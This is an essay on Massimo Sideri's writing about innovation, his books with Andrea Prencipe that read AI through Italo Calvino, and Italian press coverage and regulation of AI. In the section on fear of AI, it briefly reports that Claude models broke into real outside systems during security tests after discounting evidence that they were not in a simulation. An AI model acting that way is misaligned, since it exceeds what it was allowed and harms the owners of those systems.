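# Massimo Sideri on artificial intelligence and innovation

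## Sideri's career and account of innovation

Massimo Sideri is an Italian journalist who writes about innovation, science and technology for Corriere della Sera, a national daily based in Milan. He founded the paper's monthly Corriere Innovazione and teaches the history of innovation at Luiss, a university in Rome. His books include a history of forgotten Italian inventors and works, written with the management scholar Andrea Prencipe, that approach innovation and artificial intelligence (AI) through the novelist Italo Calvino. He also writes columns on AI.

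### Career

Sideri's published biographies differ slightly, mostly because they were written in different years and his jobs changed. The earliest, The Future of Science's *Massimo Sideri*, is undated but probably dates from between 2013 and 2017, since its list of books ends in 2013 and omits the one from 2017. Sideri was then innovation editor and columnist at the Corriere, where he had worked since 2000. He wrote two weekly columns, one on labour and the other, Smart economy, on innovation. He already covered AI, along with media, computer crime and finance. He was also innovation editor at the publisher Marsilio and edited the website of the Galileo festival, a national innovation event in Padua.

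By September 2019 he was directing the festival itself, according to *Intervista a Massimo Sideri* (2019), an interview in ADESSO, a magazine for German speakers learning Italian. Its introduction describes him as directing Corriere Innovazione and teaching at the University of Trento, and does not mention Luiss.

Sideri's post at Luiss appears only in later biographical notes. *Massimo Sideri*, an undated festival biography from Taobuk, lists him as professor of the history of innovation there. The author note to Prencipe and Sideri's *The Grammar of Innovation* is more exact, describing the post as an adjunct professorship in the socio-economic history of innovation. According to the Taobuk biography, he founded the monthly Corriere Innovazione and directed it for five years. The biography doesn't give the years, but they must include September 2019. Both notes list him as still a correspondent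 and columnist at the Corriere, so he stopped directing the monthly but stayed with the paper.

His earlier books vary in subject and genre. He wrote *Come salvarsi dal posto fisso* (2007), about escaping the permanent job; the thriller *Free Press* (2010, with Simone Scelsa); and *Banda stretta* ("Narrowband", 2011, with Francesco Caio). He then wrote quick books on the death of Steve Jobs, as well as *Tecnologismi* (2013), whose subtitle refers to the dosage and precautions for using social networks.

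### The forgotten inventors

In May 2017 Bompiani published Sideri's *La sindrome di Eustachio*, a 176-page book on discoveries and inventions that Italians made and then forgot. The title, "Eustachio syndrome", refers to Bartolomeo Eustachi, a sixteenth-century anatomist known today almost only for the Eustachian tubes, which connect the middle ear to the throat. Sideri uses the name to joke that Italians have gone deaf to their own science.

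Sideri told ADESSO that the idea came from his own ignorance. He had not known most of the stories until he came across them through curiosity and a habit of reading the plaques on Italian walls, and he later concluded that the whole country shared his ignorance. The examples he gave the magazine were spectacles, the piano, the pocket book, copyright, patent protection, the hydrofoil, the microchip, opera, banks, the @ sign, ice cream, the MP3 and the algorithms of the first search engines. Many of these are not machines. A patent law is an institution and opera is an art form, so including them with the microchip commits Sideri to a broad idea of innovation.

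His favourite case is the vacuum. Aristotle had taught that empty space cannot exist, which Sideri calls the biggest fake news in history. Evangelista Torricelli, a pupil of Galileo, showed otherwise with an experiment in 1644, before the Frenchman Blaise Pascal took it up. When a glass tube full of mercury stands upside down in a basin, the mercury sinks part of the way and leaves an airless gap at the top. Sideri says that without Torricelli there would be no light bulbs, televisions or computers, and that the discovery might have taken centuries longer.

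That gives one man too much credit. Gasparo Berti had produced a similar gap in Rome a few years earlier with a much taller tube of water, and Galileo had already puzzled over why suction pumps cannot lift water beyond a certain height. Several people were close to the same result, so a delay of centuries seems unlikely. The claim about computers is partly right. The first electronic computers switched current in evacuated glass tubes, but solid transistors replaced those long ago.

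The back cover of a book by the sociologist Massimiano Bucchi, which Fondazione Bassetti (2015) reproduced, offers a rival account, in which innovations from the fork to the Kalashnikov are collective, nonlinear processes that nobody can trace to one isolated genius. Torricelli's vacuum fits that description rather well. Sideri's point about national memory still holds, since Berti was Italian too and is even less famous, but this account weakens the idea that history would have stalled without a particular inventor.

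The second example is the pencil. Sideri credits the modern version to an Italian couple, the Bernacottis, and says that French and German firms then industrialised it and built the well-known brands. He uses the case to explain why Italian inventors end up obscure, and mixes a cultural explanation with an economic one. The cultural explanation is that Italian schools rarely discuss these inventors and teach only the most famous figures, such as Galileo. He suspects that this reflects a general reticence towards science, citing the Italian quarrel over vaccines, in which singers were given a hearing on a question that medicine had settled. The economic explanation is that scientists and entrepreneurs work in isolation from each other, whereas large companies grow out of conversation between the two. Sideri calls this Italy's biggest problem and advises young inventors to lose their fear of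 talking to people in business.

The two explanations would call for different remedies. Teaching Italian schoolchildren about the Bernacottis, for example, would not necessarily stop Italy from buying its pencils from Germany. The economic explanation seems the stronger of the two for the pencil, because brands keep names familiar and the Bernacottis never had a brand. It explains Torricelli's case less well, because he had nothing to sell.

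Sideri also says that Antonio Meucci undoubtedly invented the telephone and lost the credit to Alexander Graham Bell. As proof he cites recognition by the US Congress. But only the House of Representatives passed the resolution, in 2002, and it called for acknowledging Meucci's work in the invention of the telephone without declaring him the sole inventor.

### What innovation means

Sideri gave his fullest account of innovation in an undated interview with the online magazine Morning Future, while he headed Corriere Innovazione. Asked whether innovation and technological innovation are the same thing, he called the idea a misconception squared because it equates innovation with technology and technology with computers. He said that fire is also a technology and may have changed the world more than the internet has.

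Sideri declined to define innovation, saying that every definition he knew either failed or was circular, explaining innovation by the act of innovating. Instead, he cited a remark by Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, that citizens do not want innovation from their state, employees from their company or families from their children. Sideri takes this to mean that innovation is change and that people find comfort in things as they are. He argues that change has good and bad sides and somebody has to find the balance, so innovation "needs to be governed". He did not say who should govern it or how.

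The Bernacottis are a fair test of the idea that innovation is change. By Sideri's own account, they invented the pencil, but French and German manufacturers brought it into general use. Joseph Schumpeter, an economist whom Sideri recommends in the same interview, distinguished invention from innovation in this way, arguing that an invention has no economic importance until someone puts it into practice. The pencil therefore supports the claim that Italians invent things, but it counts against the claim in the publisher's blurb for the 2017 book that innovation has long been Italian and still is. The publisher also accuses Silicon Valley there of knowingly confusing innovation with commercial success. Speaking to ADESSO two years later, Sideri was closer to Schumpeter than to his publisher when he complained that Italy fails to turn its science into growth and jobs.

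Morning Future also asked how a journalist can write for the general public when enthusiasts and opponents of technology see everything in opposite ways. Sideri answered that people fear what they do not understand, so journalists should explain current advances clearly and without jargon, as Piero Angela did for science on Italian television in the 1970s and 1980s. He also advises starting with social effects, because nobody cares how a microchip works, but readers pay attention once they hear how the device will change their lives. He is "reasonably hopeful" himself and rejects Rousseau's noble savage, the idea that people were better before civilisation. He met Jeff Bezos and found him extraordinarily intelligent, but he is not wholly convinced by the myth of Amazon or of any other Silicon Valley giant.

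The deficit model is the view in science communication that public resistance comes from missing knowledge. It works best where there is a settled answer to pass on, as with vaccines, and less well for jobs, as Sideri's example shows. He observes that Americans of the 1960s and 1970s, when new professions had replaced old jobs, were generally better off than the families uprooted by the Great Depression in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. But this was thirty years later, and a farmer who lost his land in the 1930s could have understood the process perfectly and still had good reason to oppose it. Sideri grants that innovation has losers as well as winners, which is why he wants it governed, but his advice to journalists is mainly about helping readers seize the opportunities and not be left behind.

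Neither interview mentions AI, and Sideri says little in them about the relation between people and machines. ADESSO's introduction presents that relation as his main theme as a columnist, but none of the questions addresses it. He does say there that he dislikes the obsession with technology, though technology is fine in the right doses. He had used the same medical image on the cover of *Tecnologismi* six years earlier. This comment and his remark about microchips amount to a modest position, that a machine matters for what it does to the people who use it and that how much they use it matters too.

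### Generative AI and the laws on it

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images or other content after learning patterns from large amounts of data. Developers train a text model by having it predict how probable each possible next fragment is throughout a huge body of text. When the prediction differs from the real text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The finished model answers a question by choosing a likely fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. Further training, partly on human ratings, makes the answers more useful, but a fluent answer can still be false. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, five years after *La sindrome di Eustachio*.

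The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and sets duties according to the risk of each use. It bans some practices, places heavy obligations on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, and requires transparency about chatbots and AI-made content. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Union, 2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were due to apply in stages from February 2025 to August 2027. Fines can reach 7% of a company's turnover, according to *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026).

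In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act and postponing parts of it. The result, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were to start. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The transparency duties did begin on 2 August 2026, but companies with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial. The Omnibus also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It softened the duty to train staff, so that companies must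 now support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on AI, is dated 23 September 2025 and has been in force since 10 October 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Its 28 articles add no obligations to those of the AI Act, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025). They set principles and assign responsibilities. They also authorise up to €1 billion of state-backed venture capital for AI, cybersecurity and telecommunications companies (OECD, *Italy AI Law 132/2025*, 2026). Burelli (2026), in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, objects that the law's broad definition of "data" is at odds with the narrower categories in the AI Act and EU privacy law.

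Much of the practical content was left to government decrees. The one now in force, Legislative Decree 179/2026, took effect on 23 October 2026. It makes the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, the general supervisor of the AI market and gives the digital agency, AgID, control over the bodies that certify AI systems, as Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* explains. The government approved it on 4 August together with a second decree, which covers liability and police use of AI. According to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), the package voids dismissals decided by an automated system alone but still allows software to sort job applicants.

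## The books on Italo Calvino and artificial intelligence

Sideri wrote his books about AI with Andrea Prencipe, a former rector of Luiss who studies organisations and innovation there. The books approach AI through Italo Calvino (1923–1985), who wrote *Invisible Cities* and read about mathematics, physics and computing for ideas he could use in fiction.

### Four books in four years

The project started in Corriere Innovazione as a series called "lezioni italiane", a play on *Lezioni americane*, the Italian title of Calvino's *Six Memos for the Next Millennium*. Prencipe and Sideri's piece on quickness and slowness ran in the issue of 25 September 2020, which Cruciani (2020) previewed for the Corriere in *«lezioni italiane» di Italo Calvino*. The same issue also covered AI, in an article that was not by Prencipe or Sideri. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had tested GPT-3, a forerunner of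 ChatGPT, and found that it wrote impressively but made glaring mistakes in mathematics, ethics and semantics.

Floridi then wrote the preface to the first book, Prencipe and Sideri's *L'innovatore rampante* (2022), which covers innovation in general. Their *Il visconte cibernetico* (2023) applied the same approach to AI a year after ChatGPT came out. *The Grammar of Innovation* (2024) is a 78-page academic treatment in English. Prencipe and Sideri returned to AI in *Il cavaliere artificiale* (2025). The Italian titles adapt those of Calvino's trilogy of fantastic novels, about a baron who lives in the trees, a viscount split in two by a cannonball and a knight who does not exist.

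In June 2026 Prencipe discussed their work in Pisa at *Il Metodo Calvino* (2026), an event that the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies announced. The announcement does not name the book, which is probably *Il cavaliere artificiale*, the latest of the four. It lists AI, knowledge and critical thinking as the topics but contains no argument about them.

Prencipe and Sideri both signed every chapter of *The Grammar of Innovation*, so nothing in it can count as Sideri's view alone. Prencipe has done much of the public explaining, and the programmes in London, New York and Pisa list him without Sideri. The opening chapter, *The Calvino's Method as Grammar of Innovation* (Prencipe and Sideri, 2024), defines innovation as change that generates value, whether financial, social or of some other kind. On his own, Sideri had refused to define innovation and had stressed that change has good and bad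 sides. The joint definition mentions only the good side, which is an odd start for a method about opposites.

### The Calvino Method

Calvino wrote the memos as lectures for Harvard, each on a quality that he wanted literature to carry into the next millennium. He had finished five when he died in September 1985, before he could deliver any of them. The sixth, on consistency, he never wrote. Prencipe and Sideri set each quality against its opposite:

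| Calvino's quality | Its opposite |
|---|---|
| Lightness | Heaviness |
| Quickness | Slowness |
| Exactitude | Indeterminacy |
| Visibility | Invisibility |
| Multiplicity | Uniqueness |
| Consistency | Inconsistency |

In his text on lightness, Calvino wrote that he would defend it, and that weight had virtues too but he had less to say about them. Prencipe and Sideri go further and make it a rule that a quality has its full meaning only together with its opposite. In their account, the tension between the two looks insoluble at first but produces new ideas. To apply the method to an innovation, one takes a quality that the innovation plainly has, looks for the opposite quality in its history, and asks how each made the other possible.

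Quickness and slowness are the easiest pair to follow. Calvino illustrated them with two Roman gods, Mercury (the swift messenger) and Vulcan (the patient smith), and argued that a writer needs both qualities. In *Quickness*, Prencipe and Sideri (2024) assign the patient work to scientists and the rapid intuition to the entrepreneurs who bring an idea to market. Their example is the Covid-19 vaccine, which companies could develop quickly because scientists had already done the slow work of basic research.

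The messenger-RNA vaccines fit this well. They give human cells the instructions for making one protein of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Biologists identified messenger RNA in 1961. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter it so that it provoked much less inflammation, and other groups spent years on the fatty particles that carry it into cells. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March.

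Slow science was one of several reasons for the speed. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and infections were so common that the trials produced results within months. Slow science also does not guarantee a quick product. By 2020, researchers had worked on an HIV vaccine for more than three decades without success.

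Prencipe's second example comes from AI. In *Casa Italiana Zerilli-Marimò to Host Event Exploring The Grammar of Innovation* (2025), he told La Voce di New York that the technology behind AI algorithms has existed since the 1960s and lay dormant for decades until conditions changed. He was speaking for himself, and he exaggerates the dormancy. Researchers popularised the standard way of training neural networks in the 1980s, and banks were using such networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Enough data and fast enough chips came later. The example also changes the meaning of slowness, from the years Karikó spent solving a problem to years in which, on his account, neural networks were neglected.

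### Interpretation or prediction

If slowness can mean either patient work or neglect, almost any rapid success has some slowness behind it, and no case could disprove the method. Predicting anything would require specifying beforehand which slow field is about to produce something quickly, or under what conditions slow fields do so.

Organisation theory already had a pair of opposites that does this. In 1991 James March modelled organisations that must both explore new ideas and exploit what they already know. In his simulations, an organisation ended up knowing more when its members absorbed its shared beliefs slowly, because slow learners kept other ideas in circulation. Researchers can test this result against real firms.

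Prencipe and Sideri's partial answer is that they never promised predictions. They offer the method as a way to "interpret" innovation, and the Italian Cultural Institute, London, also presented it as an interpretative framework in *Is Innovation Grammatically Correct?*. Prencipe told La Voce di New York that the word "grammar" was a deliberate provocation, because innovation has no fixed rules and consists in making new ones. This position is coherent, but it claims less for the method, which is then worth having only if it helps people notice something they would otherwise have missed.

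In the chapter *Exactitude*, Prencipe and Sideri (2024) note that universities, research centres and firms use different jargon and have different goals, which leads to misunderstandings, delays and failed projects. They recommend a common vocabulary, a shared "syntax of action" and collaborative tools. This advice is practical, and it addresses Sideri's complaint that Italian scientists and entrepreneurs do not talk to each other. But it draws on the management scholar Paul Carlile's work on how knowledge crosses boundaries between groups, and it would be just as good without Calvino.

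Elsewhere the opposites are only loosely opposed. In *Multiplicity*, Prencipe and Sideri (2024) argue that innovation now comes from ecosystems of many organisations and that somebody must hold them together. This is a case for coordination, not uniqueness. In the last chapter, *Consistency*, Prencipe and Sideri (2024) try to write a piece on the theme of Calvino's missing lecture. They begin with Herman Melville's Bartleby, a clerk who answers every new task by saying he would prefer not to, and who finally starves. They conclude that consistency for its own sake can be fatal, so people and organisations need some inconsistency. Few managers would disagree, but it is hard to know when to be inconsistent.

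Henry Chesbrough, the management scholar known for "open innovation" and a colleague of both authors at Luiss, endorsed Prencipe and Sideri's book. He remarked that tension and paradox have been part of the subject since Schumpeter's "creative destruction". He praised how gracefully and elegantly they explore an old idea, an assessment that seems about right.

### "Cybernetics and Ghosts"

Calvino discussed writing machines before the memos, in "Cybernetics and Ghosts", a lecture he gave in Turin in November 1967. Its subtitle describes narrative as a combinatory process. He began with the earliest storytellers, who made every tale by rearranging a small stock of characters and actions. The Russian scholar Vladimir Propp had similarly reduced folk tales to variations on a single sequence of events. Calvino also drew on Oulipo, a Paris group that applied mathematics to literature. One of its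 founders, Raymond Queneau, had published a book of ten sonnets whose lines are interchangeable. With ten choices for each of fourteen lines, the book contains a hundred trillion poems.

Calvino cheerfully accepted that if writing is combination, a machine could do it. He said that writers were already machines of a kind, at least when the work was going well. He expected a first machine to produce conventional, well-ordered literature, but thought a true literature machine would break its own rules, as avant-garde writers had broken theirs.

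Lee (2025), in *Calvino and the machines*, opens with the most provocative claim in Calvino's lecture, that the world no longer needed writers. The lecture's second half, which explains the ghosts in its title, qualifies this claim considerably. Calvino compared literature to wordplay, in which a person tries combinations of sounds until one releases a thought that had been out of reach. The machine can run through the permutations, but the effect happens in a human being with an unconscious and a place in a particular society. The decisive moment of literature therefore moves from writing to reading. Barenghi (2025), who edited Calvino's collected essays, describes that moment in *Calvino apocrifo e la IA* as a click, when a ghost suddenly appears among the variants.

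A language model differs somewhat from the machine Calvino had in mind. In Queneau's sonnets every combination has equal standing, but a model tends to produce the continuations that its training has made probable. It is therefore closer to the conventional machine of the lecture than to the rebellious one. Developers can make the output more random, but this does not make the model rebellious, and someone still has to notice which results are good.

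### The viscount and the knight

The publisher presents *Il visconte cibernetico* as a test of the Calvino Method on AI. It asks whether AI will enrich humanity or is an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and whether AI makes knowledge easier to reach or trivialises it. The publisher's answer to both questions is that the opposites coexist, and it leaves judgement to people, who must understand these opposites to handle their own future. Calvino's novel is a good emblem for the method because its viscount is split into a wicked half and an unbearably virtuous one, and life improves only when a doctor sews them together. The publisher's description does not assess machine creativity or mention the 1967 lecture.

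The answer suits the second question better than the first. A student who asks a chatbot for a summary may reach the material more easily and also understand it less. But enrichment and extinction cannot both be the final outcome. Both are possible today, and the sensible response depends on how likely each is and what would change the odds. A method that consists only of keeping both in view does not help people judge either.

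The knight of the third Italian title is Agilulfo, an empty suit of white armour that walks, fights and follows every regulation. The publisher of *Il cavaliere artificiale* compares him to AI because both lack a tangible body and have real effects. Its examples of AI's effects are algorithms that select people's news, automation that transforms whole industries, and systems that simulate emotions or support medical diagnosis. The physicist Stefano Borroni Barale had already reread the same novel for *Intelligenza inesistente* (2023), a book about AI whose title means "nonexistent intelligence".

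The comparison of AI to Agilulfo is right about the effects but doubtful about the body. AI has a physical equivalent of his armour in data centres full of chips that use a great deal of electricity. Whether AI is conscious is an open question, but Agilulfo certainly is, since he is pure consciousness and will. His squire Gurdulù might be the better match, because he has a body but does not know that he exists. He turns into a duck among ducks and a frog among frogs, rather as a language model imitates whatever text it receives. A method of opposites should have led to Gurdulù, because Calvino made him Agilulfo's exact counterpart.

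### What Calvino wanted from computers

Lima (2020), in *Le tecnologie dell'informazione nella scrittura di Italo Calvino e Paolo Volponi*, gives a narrower account of Calvino's interest in the subject. After the Hungarian uprising of 1956 ended his faith in the communist project, Calvino looked for a new foundation for his writing and found it in information science. He was less interested in the social questions raised by computers than in using mathematical principles in composition, with the computer as a processor of language. Combinatorial writing also freed him from two ideas he disliked: that a text expresses its author's inspiration and that it should copy reality.

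Prencipe and Sideri use Calvino mainly for the questions that Lima puts second, such as work, inequality and politics. Lima associates these more with Paolo Volponi, a Marxist novelist and company executive who looked at technology from the factory floor. In his writing, machines sometimes free people from degrading work but more often subject them to the logic of profit. Lima also finds in him an unresolved conflict between hope for technology and fear of it, similar to the coexistence of opposites that Prencipe and Sideri attribute to Calvino. On her evidence, Volponi would be a better guide than Calvino to AI's effect on jobs.

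Her study supports them on Calvino's general attitude. He was open to new technology but not uncritical of it, and thought that nostalgic gloom wasted the chance to influence events. In 1954 he welcomed television because it brought entertainment to rural areas without theatres or cinemas. In a 1967 exchange in the Corriere della Sera, the writer Anna Maria Ortese feared that space exploration would take the poetry out of the Moon, and Calvino pointed to Galileo as proof that science can feed the literary imagination. Her study claims less for Calvino than *La memoria del mondo di Italo Calvino* (Di Franco, 2023), which presents him as having perfectly foreseen today's technology.

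### Four imitation cities

On 10 August 2025 the Corriere's Sunday supplement, la Lettura, published four imitations of *Invisible Cities*, the novel in which Marco Polo describes imaginary cities to Kublai Khan. Four AI programs had each written one. They accompanied an article by Giuseppe Antonelli on large language models, so they are no evidence of what Sideri thinks. Barenghi reviewed them nine days later:

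| Program | City | Barenghi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Selenia | Not bad, could improve |
| Gemini | Eufemia | So-so |
| Copilot | Riflessia | Rather insipid |
| ChatGPT | Anèlia | Rather insipid |

Gemini's city has the same name as one of Calvino's, where merchants from seven nations meet to exchange memories. The experiment was very informal, with one text from each program and one critic, who knew which program had written each text. The programs are also more than a year old now.

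Barenghi was not much interested in the ranking. He writes that selling an imitation as genuine Calvino would be a matter for a fraud trial more than for literary criticism. He partly agrees with Calvino and accepts that readers will decide. If a novel by an AI becomes an unexpected success, he thinks critics should study it as they study any other bestseller.

Barenghi disagrees with Calvino about what readers look for. He argues that people speak and write for a purpose, and that a reader inevitably searches a literary text for its author's intentions. Readers look up an author's life and go to festivals hoping to meet the writer. If machines regularly supplied fiction, readers would invent a person behind the text, and he fears a form of mass alienation in which buying and selling is the only relationship left. Calvino's ghost requires only a reader and a society, whereas Barenghi thinks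 the reader also needs somebody to have written the book. The two views could be tested against each other, because if Calvino is right, a reader moved by a story should lose nothing essential on learning that a machine wrote it.

Barenghi much prefers Oulipo's own homage, *Les villes indivisibles* (2024), which has 55 new cities under headings such as borders, work and illness. Not all of them resemble Calvino's, but he does not mind, because he wants originality from literature. The four programs were unlikely to produce any, since their task was to imitate.

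## Columns and interviews on AI, its dangers and its regulation

Many of Sideri's columns for the Corriere della Sera are behind a paywall, so it is hard to establish what he thinks of ChatGPT, the warnings of existential risk, the AI Act or Law 132/2025, or what he has asked AI researchers and executives in interviews. One signed article from 2023, on the carbon footprint of email, is easier to characterize. There is much more evidence about the newspaper, which shows the views published alongside Sideri's but cannot establish his own.

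### The carbon cost of an email

Sideri's "E-mail volant, CO2 manet" appeared in *Trasformazioni digitali* (2023), an issue of Civiltà delle Macchine on digital change. The magazine is linked to the defence and aerospace company Leonardo. The title, meaning "emails fly away, CO2 remains", adapts a Latin proverb that spoken words fly away and written ones remain. According to the issue's introduction, Sideri explains digital technology's effect on the environment with the very simple example of how much CO2 an email produces. The example follows his own advice to journalists to start from readers' lives.

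An email's carbon footprint depends heavily on what one counts. An email uses electricity in the sender's and recipient's devices, in the network between them and in the data centres that store it, and a full estimate adds a share of the emissions from making this equipment. The best-known figures are by Mike Berners-Lee, a British researcher on carbon footprints. In 2010 he estimated 4 grams for an ordinary email. Ten years later he estimated 0.3 grams for a short email between two laptops, but 17 grams for one that takes ten minutes to write and three to read. Most of the difference comes from the time people spend at their laptops, which they might well have spent there anyway.

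Such averages are a poor guide to what one more email adds. Servers and network equipment draw much of their power whether or not a particular message is sent, so skipping a thank-you note saves almost nothing. In 2019 the energy supplier Ovo calculated that Britain would save 16,433 tonnes of carbon a year if every adult sent one fewer thank-you email a day. Even if that figure is right, it is less than 0.01% of British emissions. The email example helps people notice that the internet has a physical side, but the saving it suggests hardly matters.

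The same problem arises with AI. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model caused 0.03 grams of emissions, a tenth of Berners-Lee's figure for a short email. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Google left out the user's device and the training of the model. AI's environmental impact seems negligible when measured by single prompts, but the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. The decisions that matter are therefore mostly about where companies build data centres and what powers them.

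### Fear of AI and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter that became known as the pause letter. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months to allow time to develop shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused. On 30 May another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

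That spring, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of any age check among other reasons. ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks.

Five days after the extinction statement, two of Sideri's colleagues, Daniele Manca and Gianmario Verona, published *Non dobbiamo avere paura dell'intelligenza (artificiale)* (2023) in Corriere della Sera. Manca, a deputy editor of the paper, and Verona, a management scholar and former rector of Bocconi University, tell readers not to be afraid of AI. They compare the call for a pause to children looking for an excuse to stop a game once they start losing. They also say AI's creators proposed the pause, which is only partly right. Musk co-founded OpenAI but had left years earlier, and the company's leaders did not sign the letter calling for it.

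Manca and Verona are less complacent than their title suggests. They accept that generative AI is a real leap, because it does new things as well as doing old things faster. They take seriously the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that a machine with a command of language can persuade and manipulate people. They also worry about invented facts and praise Europe for working on flexible rules. They are confident because humanity has mastered challenges such as fire by accepting them, and they think it would be "bizarre" to fear something that humans made. They end by saying they are convinced that people are mastering AI as well, then correct this to believing it, at least for now.

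The correction was wise, since we have no reason to trust something just because humans made it. Humans also made nuclear weapons, and governments negotiated treaties to limit them largely because they feared them. AI can also surprise its developers, because they train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they were not.

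Manca and Verona also recall an earlier belief that ChatGPT was like a big rear-view mirror, limited to the past because it learned from text people had already written. They were giving up this belief in 2023, and it has since become harder to defend. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

None of this can be attributed to Sideri. He told Morning Future that people fear what they do not understand, but he was talking about technology in general. The remark applies better to ordinary readers' unease about ChatGPT than to the pause letter. Bengio and Russell understood AI very well, and Sideri's remedy, a clear explanation without jargon, would not have reassured them.

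Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied that it drew attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. A study of the Italian press made the same complaint three years later.

### The Corriere's coverage in 2024

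Carrer and Chiusi (2026), in *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, analysed 563 items about AI from the print editions of four Italian dailies. They did the study for the Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights association, with support from Open Society Foundations. For each item, they recorded the section, page, type, author, companies mentioned and keywords. They also summarised its frame, the angle from which it presents its subject, for example as a business opportunity or a danger.

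| Newspaper | Period in 2024 | Items | Main frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Il Sole 24 Ore | 1 May to 31 July | 211 | A tool for firms and public administration |
| Corriere della Sera | 1 May to 3 July | 200 | An economic matter and a neutral tool |
| La Repubblica | 1 May to 31 July | 54 | A conflict over power, work and culture |
| Il Giornale | 1 May to 15 August | 97 | A source of profit and a threat to humanity |

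The four counts add up to 562, apparently because of an error in the count for La Repubblica, which also appears as 56. The search method is a bigger problem for comparison. The researchers searched the Corriere in a digital archive but had to read La Repubblica and Il Giornale on paper in libraries, which they warn made omissions more likely. Even so, the Corriere clearly printed a lot about AI, more than three items a day.

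Of its 200 items, 38% were in economics sections, 24.5% in general news and politics, and 21.5% in culture and entertainment. Just under 60% were full articles, about 28% were short notices or boxes, and about 10% were editorials or comments. The companies mentioned most often were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Italian start-ups and large firms were the only other notable group, and they appeared much less often.

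Nearly a tenth of the items were about festivals, conferences and other events. Carrer and Chiusi note that Corriere journalists often spoke at them and that the newspaper was sometimes a partner. Covering events is a cheap and legitimate way to fill a culture page, but the guests tend to be well-known people with something to promote, and it is awkward for a newspaper to criticise an event it is a partner in.

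Their main criticism is that the Corriere presented the benefits of AI as real and its risks as hypothetical. The benefits were faster drug development, earlier diagnosis of cancer and a long list of products from Italian start-ups. The risks were the loss of human creativity, emotional dependence on chatbots and the extinction of humanity, sometimes with references to films such as *Her*. The newspaper rarely covered harm that AI was already doing, apart from scams with deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people) and breaches of copyright, which affect the Corriere's own business. Only one item dealt with the failings of systems that claim to recognise emotions, and none questioned the use of AI by the police or at borders.

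Some of the evidence for this fits the description badly. One of the supposedly real benefits is the entrepreneur Sergio Dompé's claim that AI could create 300,000 jobs and add €80 billion to Italy's GDP. Another is a consultant's promise that new medicines will arrive in half the time. Both are predictions, like the warnings of extinction. The examples show that the newspaper attached figures and company names to hopeful predictions and left the gloomy ones to philosophers. Carrer and Chiusi also don't count how many items treated risks or benefits in each way, or report checking whether a second reader would classify the items as they did. The section percentages are therefore better supported than the verdict about risks, although the number and variety of the examples make that verdict plausible.

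Some writers on the comment pages dissented. Massimo Gaggi argued in an editorial that existential risk was a worry of the past and that people should now deal with less apocalyptic but more real dangers, such as new viruses and disinformation. The researchers have a similar preference for concrete dangers. They found nobody in the sample who wanted to halt or ban AI, or even some forms of it, although the pause letter had been published little more than a year earlier.

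### Rules in general and the AI Act in particular

Carrer and Chiusi recorded the keywords "regulation" and "rules" 22 times across the 200 Corriere items, but "AI Act" only seven times. People quoted in the newspaper often called for rules, preferably light and global ones, without discussing the detailed law that the EU was then completing. Emma Marcegaglia, a former head of the employers' federation Confindustria, wanted a minimum of regulation that would work for everybody. Verona, who had praised Europe's rule-making the year before, now complained in an editorial that regulation was slow and hoped it would not be too invasive. The newspaper gave more space to a certification mark proposed by Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, the Vatican's work on the ethics of algorithms and 152 pages of guidelines from a business association in Milan.

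The timing excuses only some of this. Carrer and Chiusi describe their period as following the AI Act's entry into force, although that came on 1 August 2024, four weeks after the Corriere sample ends. A newspaper might reasonably wait until a law applies before publishing a practical guide to it. But EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May, in the middle of the sample, which was an obvious occasion to explain what it banned and what it would cost companies.

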